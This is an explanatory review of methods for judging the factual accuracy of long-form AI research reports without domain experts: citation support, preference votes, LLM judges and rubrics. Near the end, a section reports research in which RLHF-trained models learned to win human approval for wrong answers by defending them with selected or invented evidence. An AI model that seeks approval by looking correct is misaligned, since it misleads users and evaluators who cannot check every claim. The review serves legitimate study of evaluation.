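# Evaluating the factual accuracy of long-form research answers without domain experts

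## What makes a research answer correct, and why experts are seldom there to judge it

A long-form research answer is a reply of several paragraphs or pages to a research question, usually with citations. AI agents called deep research systems now produce such answers on demand by searching many sources. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent breaks the question into smaller queries, gathers and filters material from the web, software tools and local files, keeps and revises notes, and writes an answer that names its sources. People use these answers for market analysis, policy briefs and similar work.

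No answer key exists for a report of this kind. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, illustrates this with a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One report models total demand and tests how much the forecast depends on its assumptions about income. Another groups older consumers by age, income and living situation and looks for business opportunities in each group. Both address the task, but neither could serve as the standard for marking the other.

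Correctness is judged for each single claim, a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Some sentences contain no claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking for deep research reports, sets aside headings, open questions, opinions, speculation and announcements of future work. The rest of a report can be checked in principle, though checking can mean several different things.

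### Four questions to ask of a report

The simplest check is whether the cited source exists. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, includes a report that cites a "Public Data Management Regulation" for which no legal source could be found. An evaluator without legal training can check this by looking up the title, case number or web address.

A claim counts as supported when a named source contains what the claim asserts, so citing a real source is not enough. Another report in *LegalCiteTrust* cites a genuine appellate judgment about a family property dispute and states that the court treated the arrangement as a gift contract. One party had argued this, but the court rejected the argument. A hurried reader who searched the judgment for "gift contract" would find the phrase and might be satisfied. Many failures of support are partial in this way. *Verified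 Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, grades support on five levels because a yes-or-no verdict hides cases where the source contains the claim but the answer has dropped a critical qualifier, reversed the direction of a finding or moved it into a context that changes its meaning.

A claim is accurate if it is true as far as the best available evidence shows, whatever source the report cites for it. To judge accuracy, an evaluator therefore has to check the claim against other evidence as well as the cited source.

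The last question is what the report leaves out. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that a report can cite a study correctly and convince a reader who does not know that several other teams failed to replicate it. Each sentence about that study could be true and well supported, and the conclusion would still be unreliable. The report on Japan that ignores consumer groups is narrower than its rival, but that omission doesn't make it less correct. However, it forecasts stable total demand only if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population, and leaving out that condition would mislead readers. This is probably the hardest of the four questions for a reader from outside the field, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

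### Supported but false, true but unsupported

Support and accuracy are easy to confuse, and two short claims show how they come apart. Menick and colleagues built GopherCite, a question-answering model that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported. It is also false. The opposite case comes from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written investment research. A report put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but the page it cited could not be found. The evaluators searched a web archive and concluded that the page had never existed. (An archive holds only what it has captured, so this is strong evidence and a little short of proof.)

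The Red Bull answer reflects a large gap between answers that a quotation supports and answers that are true. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same set of GopherCite's answers twice, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When raters could see the quotations, they found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they instead compared the answers alone with the test's lists of correct and incorrect replies, they found only 22.2% both true and informative. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary questions. But part of the cause would remain. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something has nothing true to quote.

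In research reports, the more likely problem is that a source is old, disputed or one of several. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that ADHD medications do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports the claim, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The later study measured a broader outcome, so the two do not directly contradict each other, but the claim now needs a qualification that is not in the 2011 study. An evaluator who read only that study would correctly mark the claim as supported but would miss the later finding.

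*DREAM* (2026), a proposal for evaluating deep research reports, tests this possibility with 15 claims. Each claim has a true version that cites a valid source and a false version that cites a real but misleading page that matches it. The misleading pages were chosen so that the false versions would pass a standard citation check. Fifteen hand-made pairs cannot show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a false report can get a perfect citation score.

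Estimates of how often reports are wrong depend heavily on what the evaluators measured. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, evaluators could not verify 10–20% of claims from their citations. That range includes both true claims with bad references, like the Synopsys one, and plain errors, such as a report that dated the close of a British competition inquiry to February 2024 when the cited government page gives 3 November. Excluding claims they had deliberately falsified, Huang and colleagues found 27.0% of claims unsupported. They label a claim "supported" only if no equally credible source contradicts it, which brings the label close to accuracy. But they oversampled important and suspicious claims, and the reports came from 2025 systems, so 27% is a poor estimate of the error rate in a typical report today.

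### Why no expert is at hand

Someone who knows the subject is the obvious person to check a research answer, but is usually not available. People tend to commission a report on a question because they cannot answer it themselves, and an organisation that compares systems across dozens of fields would need a specialist for each.

Even specialists struggle to verify a whole report because there is so much to check. Huang and colleagues tried to verify whole reports against the published literature in a pilot before their main study. A single report could contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and one hard claim could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across several technical papers. Annotators concentrated well on the first few claims, but then their attention declined.

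The pilot also showed how narrow expertise is. The researchers asked PhD-level annotators who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models (training by reward) to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers), and asked retrieval specialists to do the reverse. Although both topics belong to language-model research, the annotators often worked more slowly and made more errors on the neighbouring topic. Someone who had moved on from retrieval to another topic could also fall behind its recent literature. Huang and colleagues report these observations without figures, so the size of the loss is unknown. For the purpose of judging a report, a non-expert is anyone without working knowledge of the question's field, including a distinguished specialist in a neighbouring field.

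In the pilot, adding a second specialist raised agreement without improving the verdicts, because second annotators whose field was slightly mismatched often deferred to the first. For the main study, the team recruited PhD students who had published on the reports' topics and had them check a sample of claims from each report. Checking the final set of 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 20 hours per report and 25 minutes per claim, including repeat passes over the same claims. Experts working alone still make many mistakes, and in *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, domain experts who verified claims agreed only moderately with one another.

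In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators from a professional annotation company each labelled 1,952 claims from AI answers in Japanese. For each claim, they had up to ten candidate web pages, already gathered, to inspect in a fixed order. The work took 294 person-hours, or about three minutes per judgement. These claims differed in kind from those in a specialist's research report, so the gap between three minutes and 25 doesn't measure how much time the ready-made evidence saved. It does suggest that an evaluator without experts might save time by having another person or a program search for evidence in advance.

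The shortage of experts matters more as AI systems do more of the research themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, argues that the open question is whether anyone can verify the claims they produce.

### Quotations as a substitute for knowing the subject

The difficulty is older than deep research systems. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied paragraph-length answers to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The questions covered history, politics, biology and many other subjects, but the annotators were mostly computer science graduate students. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. Even though they could consult Wikipedia, they found correctness hard to assess and told the researchers that domain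 experts would judge it better.

One experiment in that study shows how little such a comparison can reveal. Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked people to choose between the two resulting answers. In one setting, 40% preferred the answer written with relevant documents and 33% the one written with random documents, with the rest tied. In another setting, the answers written with random documents came out slightly ahead. The results were close mainly because the system largely ignored its documents either way, so they don't prove that the readers were careless. But the readers' votes didn't show whether an answer had evidence behind it.

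For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to use a text-based web browser and save extracts from the pages it visited. Raters saw these extracts as references alongside the answer. The raters, who were contractors, judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then chose the better of two answers. The instructions did not require them to do their own research. A claim passed if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The researchers reasoned that people find it much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether a technical claim is true, and that they could write clearer instructions for the easier task. A comparison took about ten minutes, and labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*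 (2023) notes that both this project and the earlier one relied on non-experts, and that WebGPT's raters had evidence documents.

GopherCite narrowed the task further, to one answer with one verbatim quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both criteria on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that required an explanation.

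Both teams recognized the limits of their approach. Raters who judge only the evidence a system shows them will reward it for showing convincing evidence, and Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encouraged the model to cherry-pick its references. Their labellers also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. Quoted sources let a non-expert judge fairly well whether an answer is supported. Judging whether it is accurate then depends on how far the sources deserve trust, and the quotations don't help a non-expert notice what the answer omits.

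### Two invented reports

In this invented example, two systems each write a report answering the same research question. Report A contains 40 checkable claims, 30 of them cited. Report B contains 80 claims, 70 of them cited.

A non-expert can see that B is longer and cites a larger share of its claims, 87.5% against 75%. Voters tend to like both features, but neither is a measure of how many claims are true. Suppose each report contains four false claims. A is then wrong in 10% of its claims and B in 5%, but a reader who relies on everything in either report will accept four false claims. If A's recommendation depends on one of them, the recommendation is unsupported regardless of the error rate.

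At three minutes a claim, one person could check all of A in two hours and all of B in four. At 25 minutes a claim, A would take about 17 hours and B about 33. An evaluator short of time might check only the citations, which would cover 30 claims in A and 70 in B. That would leave ten claims in each report unchecked, along with anything that either report left out.

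## What people reward when they choose between two answers

If readers from outside the field saw the two invented reports side by side, most would probably vote for Report B, which is longer and has more citations. Preference votes, which record which of two answers someone judges better overall, are an easy way to compare research systems because they require no answer key or expert. Public leaderboards use hundreds of thousands of them. But a vote for B doesn't show whether the reader preferred its evidence, coverage or appearance, so researchers have had to infer the reasons from patterns across many votes.

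### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, made the method popular. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks one answer, calls a tie or rejects both. The site's operators then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. It gives each system a strength, q, and converts the gap between two strengths into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

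Two systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a strength gap of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance of winning. A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert these strengths into Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

A strength estimated in this way absorbs whatever voters liked, including a habit of writing at length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes a correction that adds a term for style:

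P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γz)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the votes. With several style features, each has its own γ and z. LMSYS used answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that the higher figure partly reflects the effect of length.

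Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, applied the same method to 12,652 votes on systems that search the web and cite their sources. They estimated a length coefficient of 0.334. Between two equally strong systems, an answer one unit longer should therefore win σ(0.334), or 58%, of the votes. This advantage equals about 58 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between the first and sixth of the twelve systems on their leaderboard.

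The 58% depends on what "one unit longer" means. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. It then "normalizes" the result, which the post doesn't define but usually means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pairs typically differ. If Report B is twice as long as Report A, the ratio is one third. If that happens to be one standard deviation among the pairs voters saw, B wins 58% of the votes. If the model used the raw ratio instead, B would win only 53%, and an answer would win 58% only against a blank one. So the figure describes a typical gap in length between two answers, and a slightly longer answer gains much less.

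When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and may also be right more often, in which case the correction removes some credit for real quality as well as for padding. Arena later extended the correction to the emotional tone of answers and repeated the warning.

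### Citations, relevant or not

Readers can see an answer's length and number of citations at a glance, but they have to open a source to find out whether it supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues used Search Arena to test whether voters' choices reflected this difference. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they recorded 24,069 conversations with 11,650 users in 136 countries, and about half of the conversations ended in a vote.

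Voters preferred answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, the researchers then fetched the cited pages and had a language model label each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations involved loosely related pages, invented connections and inferences that departed slightly from the source, which a voter would have had little chance of noticing without opening the page.

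There are two reasons to be cautious about the similarity between the coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. A model assigned the labels, and people checked only some of them. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, which could make the two coefficients more similar. Still, if voters had been checking sources with any regularity, irrelevant citations should have had a noticeably lower coefficient.

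More knowledgeable voters may behave differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. The coefficients for length and citation count were only 0.141 and 0.039. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by almost the same amount (−0.154).

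The table below converts the coefficients from the three platforms into the chance that an answer with one more unit of a feature beats an otherwise equal rival.

| One unit more of | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| Citations of any kind | not estimated | 55% | 51% |
| Supporting citations | not estimated | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | not estimated | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting ones) |

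The researchers' expertise probably explains some of the result in the last column, but the platform also differed. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting from the answers and gave both models the same 30 passages from the literature. If this made answers on SciArena vary less in length, one standard deviation there is fewer words, and the coefficient would be smaller even if voters liked length just as much. Familiarity with the topic also mattered in the team's own checks. Three team members reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the material. They considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

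*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) reanalyzes 12,249 of the SciArena votes and adds more factors to the model, including the variety of an answer's citations. Four citations to four different papers score 2 on its measure of variety, and four citations to the same paper score 0. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in standard deviations for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

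Citation count had a slightly positive effect in the first analysis and a negative one in the second, although both used votes from the same platform. The effect of length went from clearly positive to slightly negative and was no longer significant. The results probably differ because the second model separated the number of citations from their variety, and length from content. Anyone who quotes a "length effect" or a "citation effect" should therefore also report the other variables in the model. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern for citations in a second dataset of only 169 comparisons. In that dataset, PhD-level annotators also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a fault that a non-expert could spot just as well.

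### Comprehensive, direct or well presented

A longer answer may cover more of the subject, take longer to reach the point, or have more headings. Some of these qualities can make a reader prefer the answer and others can put the reader off, but a single vote records only the overall preference.

The reanalysis by Hou and colleagues gives some evidence that researchers reward coverage more than length. Besides length, the team measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. One standard deviation more of this unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points. The measure compares wording and meaning but doesn't check accuracy, so invented findings also count as unique content.

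Experts in particular seem to care about completeness. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare pairs of answers and explain their choices. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and produced 260 judgements. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by WebGPT's non-expert raters. The specialists mentioned factual correctness 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness decided the specialists' choice 12 times and the non-experts' 6 times. The two groups had judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, so the groups may differ less than these counts suggest.

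One of the questions was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. A specialist preferred an answer that named hormonal and environmental causes over one that offered a single theory, but pointed out that both had missed genetics. A non-expert could have seen that the first answer covered more, but not that both had left out a major cause. The specialist's vote doesn't record that omission either, because it shows only which answer the specialist preferred.

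Raters often weigh directness against coverage. WebGPT's non-expert raters were far more likely than the specialists to give conciseness or specific detail as a deciding reason, and both are easy to judge without knowing the subject. The preference for longer answers also varies with the kind of question. On Search Arena, the length coefficient for simple factual look-ups was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Most research questions are closer to that platform's requests for analysis, which received answers averaging 393 words, compared with 168 for look-ups.

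Raters heavily penalize refusals to answer, which are the extreme case of indirectness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts while another group gave each text an overall score. Refusals lowered the score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the exact sizes of these effects may not apply to research reports.

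Specialists don't agree on how to trade these qualities off. In Xu and Song's study, agreement among experts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different priorities. Two economists can agree that one answer is more complete and the other easier to follow, and still vote differently. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both experts and non-experts.

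Style is harder to defend as a reason for a vote, and it can also distort a rater's view of the facts. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. They checked 300 of these themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, more so when the text sounded confident and less so when it sounded cautious. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

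Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score, at 0.68. The correlation doesn't establish which caused which, since better answers may deserve a more confident tone. The researchers also did the expert checking themselves and admit that this was not strictly unbiased. If the effect carries over to research reports, it works against careful writing. The claim about ADHD medications and heart disease needs a qualification to be accurate, but a non-expert could find the qualified version weaker than the blunt one.

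Raters who generally dislike an answer can also rate its facts lower, even when accuracy is a separate question. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms.

People say they value factual answers, but their ratings also depend on length and style. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said what they valued in AI responses and then rated 29,347 of them. They gave factual and informative responses an importance score of 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. When they rated actual responses, however, length, formatting and the wording of refusals mattered at least as much as text features chosen to represent the stated values.

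The participants may still have been sincere. They may have cared about facts and relied on surface cues to guess which response had them. The text features were rough proxies and did not measure whether anything was true, and people who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Concrete requests were more informative than general values. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

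### How much accuracy counts

The strongest evidence that voters care about accuracy comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 30 November 2026), which analysed 128,317 Arena votes cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025. The researchers had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how this score, style and the identity of the model each affected the vote. The accuracy score had the largest effect of the three. With everything else equal, a typical voter picks an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, and almost never picks an answer scored 0.

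Most of that effect comes from bad answers. Near the top of the scale, people choose a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time, while they choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. One standard deviation is about a threefold difference in length, judging from the spread of lengths in the data. Under the scoring rules, a 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim. Together, the two estimates imply that people would choose an answer with such a flaw over a flawless answer a third as long about 52% of the time.

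Accuracy also counts for less on some prompts. Where the winning answers tend to be long and full of lists, tables and links, the advantage of an answer scoring 10 for accuracy over one scoring 7 shrinks from 57% to 54%. Research reports look a lot like those answers, although the study did not examine them separately. The main model estimates that 16% of voters give accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. A version without that assumption fits equally well and estimates that 10% of voters mildly prefer inaccurate answers.

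In a simpler analysis of the same data, Fradkin and colleagues grouped the scores into low, middle and high. When two answers fell into different groups, the more accurate one won 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Random voting would give 50%, so votes carry some information about accuracy, but not a great deal.

All of these figures use judged accuracy, which is the opinion of a language model, GLM 5.2, that saw only the question and the answer. It was instructed to ignore style and length, but it had no sources to consult, so it could catch only errors that conflicted with its own knowledge or with another part of the answer. One answer stated that China's college entrance examination falls on the last weekend of June and then gave the dates as 7 and 8 June, and the judge marked it down to 5. A false figure from an obscure report, stated consistently, would be much harder to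 catch. Where a question had no checkable content, the judge instead scored how consistent the answer was and how well it followed instructions.

The researchers checked the scores by having a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of 2,800 answers. The two models put an answer in the same group 81% of the time. They agreed well on high scores, but the second model kept only 46% of the first model's middle group in the middle and put most of the rest in a higher group. Disagreement rose from 17% to 27% when the prompt or the answer was long.

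Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement with the facts. Both models may have the same gaps in knowledge, and a confident tone could bias both models and the voter. The accuracy score would then predict votes partly because the judge and the voter had made the same mistake. The study can't measure how often that happens. Its finding is best read as evidence that people tend to reject answers that a capable model rates as plainly wrong.

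Voters can also prefer one system to another when the two are almost equally accurate. Miroyan and colleagues tested search systems on 500 short factual questions. All of them got between 89% and 93% right, but their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini with search, which won least often, answered 91.2% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won most often, answered 90.6%. Short questions that nearly every system can answer don't show how accurate the systems are in longer work, but the voters were clearly responding to something this test didn't measure.

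### Models that vote in place of people

Collecting human votes takes time, so developers often use an LLM judge or a reward model instead. An LLM judge is a language model that reads two answers and picks one. A reward model is trained to predict which answer people would prefer, and its scores can guide the training of other models. Both learn from human writing or votes and have picked up some human preferences.

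*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction to an automatic leaderboard whose judge favoured longer answers. The method fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This correction raised the correlation between the leaderboard's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. However, Chatbot Arena's ranking is also based on preference votes, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected ranking better reflects factual accuracy.

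Both human and model judges can also tolerate factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) used a model to help write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the SciArena pairs without access to the cited sources. All four favored varied citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers who had judged the same pairs. Gemma and Qwen, two general-purpose models, also strongly preferred longer answers. Adding an instruction meant to counter that preference changed at most 3% of each model's verdicts.

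The fourth model, Skywork, is a reward model trained to judge answers. It had almost no preference for length, which suggests that training can remove this bias. But one standard deviation more citations lowered the chance that Skywork would choose an answer by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the researchers. An evaluator who checked only for length bias would have approved Skywork and missed its larger bias against citations.

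LLM judges also predict expert votes poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 model configurations on 2,000 SciArena pairs in which the researcher had a clear preference. The best, OpenAI's o3, matched the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a different sample, two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed on 82% of pairs. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Even a judge that matched every vote would only reproduce the researchers' preferences, including their mistakes.

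### Training a system to win votes

Biases in votes matter more when developers train models on those votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This should make the model more accurate if people approve answers because they are correct, but if people approve answers because they look correct, the model can gain just as much by becoming more convincing.

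In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both with known answers. Training did not make the models better at either task, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people approved by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 on the programs. On the passages, the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, which is close to what Nakano and colleagues had warned about with WebGPT.

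The experiment used models that are small by today's standards and put people under time pressure, so its numbers do not describe current research systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model. It requires only a reward based on approval and a reviewer who cannot check everything, such as a non-expert with a 40-claim report.

Later evidence shows how much a system can gain in votes without becoming more accurate. Fradkin and colleagues turned the tastes of simulated users into short written instructions, such as a request for tables or concise answers, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no training or new human votes. Their model of voters predicted that the intended user would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, with links alone accounting for 42%. Changes in judged accuracy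 contributed little. Links raise the predicted preference whether or not they work, and the researchers note that some of the added links may not.

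## Scoring an answer point by point instead of picking a winner

Researchers who build an automatic way of scoring reports usually test it by checking whether it picks the same winners as people. But people's votes depend on more than accuracy, so it is unclear what agreement with them shows. At the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* by comparing experts' votes with a method that scores several qualities separately.

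### Votes compared with separate scores

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for scientific AI agents, introduced ScholarQA-CS2, which uses 100 computer science questions that people had typed into a research tool. An LLM judge scores each answer for coverage (how many of the necessary points it includes), relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support). The overall score is the average of the four.

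Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators, four in computer science and one in mathematics, and had them judge reports in three settings:

- **Random questions.** Annotators read three reports on a question, drawn from six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and two annotators judged each one. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports.
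- **Near-experts.** The four computer scientists each chose five questions in or near their own area. They rated every report on the separate qualities before awarding medals, which took 90 minutes per comparison and produced 60 pairs.
- **Deep experts.** All five annotators each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports in the same way. This produced 75 pairs.

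On the random questions, annotators agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three outcomes (either report wins, or a tie). This count is strict because it treats a tie against a narrow win as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs could add at most 22.5 points, so the higher figure seems to reflect full credit. If so, the annotators chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

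ScholarQA-CS2's overall score matched the annotators' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The team also measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems, averaged over all questions, and 0.25 for individual reports. Without ties, these values would mean that the annotators and ScholarQA-CS2 put about 70% of pairs of systems and about 62% of pairs of reports in the same order. Agreement is higher for systems because averaging over many questions cancels some of the error and personal taste in single judgements.

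Six systems make only 15 pairs, so one system can change the result a lot. Annotators ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, fifth, while ScholarQA-CS2 ranked it second. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rises to 0.70. Agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. The method agreed with people on 83.7% of answer pairs from one strong and one weak system, but on only 43.4% of those from the two best systems. A developer could therefore make a scoring method look valid by testing it on systems that differ widely in quality.

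The coverage and relevance scores matched annotators' judgments more often when annotators rated each quality separately. The coverage score matched overall preferences on only 25% of pairs in both expert settings, but it matched the same annotators' ratings of coverage on 58% of pairs for near-experts and 60% for deep experts. For relevance, agreement rose from 32% to 43% for near-experts and from 23% to 55% for deep experts. Agreement for citation precision hardly changed. A score can therefore match overall preferences poorly because annotators cared about something else, even when it measures the quality it was designed for reasonably well.

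The LLM judge also resembled near-experts more than deep experts. Its overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%) and deep experts' on 43 of 75 (57.3%). Chance could easily produce that gap, and the two groups judged different questions. A follow-up on 151 disagreements about relevance adds some support. Annotators saw the judge's verdict and, where available, its reasoning. Near-experts switched to the judge's view more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference a matter of opinion. None of the annotators was far outside the field, so the study doesn't show how the judge compares with a true non-expert.

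With five annotators, each person's priorities also affect the results. One annotator's votes mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's mostly followed citation recall and relevance. It is therefore safest to use preference votes to rank systems over many questions, ideally with more voters. The votes are weak evidence that one report is better than another, and even weaker evidence about any single quality, such as coverage.

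### Using an expert once

Judging coverage requires knowing what a good answer should contain, which a non-expert doesn't. Before grading begins, an expert can supply this knowledge by writing a rubric that lists the points an answer should include and the mistakes it should avoid, with a weight for each. A non-expert or an LLM judge can then check any number of reports for each item.

Rubrics take a long time to write. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, spent more than 2,800 hours on a benchmark of 101 questions, or about 28 hours per question. That is more than the roughly 20 hours Huang and colleagues' experts needed to check one report, but a rubric can be reused for every later report on the same question. A rubric saves no expert time for someone who needs a single answer to a new question.

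LLM judges can apply good rubrics about as consistently as people do. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each point in the rubric. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and the two best models agreed with the experts at 0.60. This comparison doesn't show whether the rubrics contain the right points.

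The expert knowledge in a rubric seems to matter more than its level of detail. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that removed parts of rubrics and had models grade the same answers again. Removing the detailed criteria and grade levels made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained. The grading broke down when the experiment removed the official answer too. This part of the experiment used only five questions, but a larger study of research reports suggests the same.

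*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. It graded every report on the same 101 items, and a domain expert wrote guidance for each task listing what an adequate report should contain. Five LLM judges scored 45 reports that pairs of experts had also rated. When the judges were simply asked for an overall rating, their scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts'. After quality dimensions and then the 101 items were added, the correlation was 0.64. Adding the expert guidance raised it to 0.73, close to the 0.81 between experts. Grading a report, including an automatic check of its claims, cost between $0.50 and $1.

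The wording of the points and the scoring options also affect how closely an LLM's verdicts match people's. Sharma and colleagues compared LLM verdicts with those of nine human annotators using macro F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when each point could only be marked met or unmet, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third option. Adding short examples to the points raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03, but having a language model expand and rephrase the points lowered it by about 0.2. The researchers suggest that the rewriting changed the points' meaning and emphasis.

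### Who writes the points

Human experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, although benchmark creators use the word "expert" loosely. Sharma and colleagues mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks and works only on familiar topics. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a third made final changes. This produced 2,593 points, or about 26 per question. Some of these experts would count as non-experts by the standard of Huang and colleagues' pilot.

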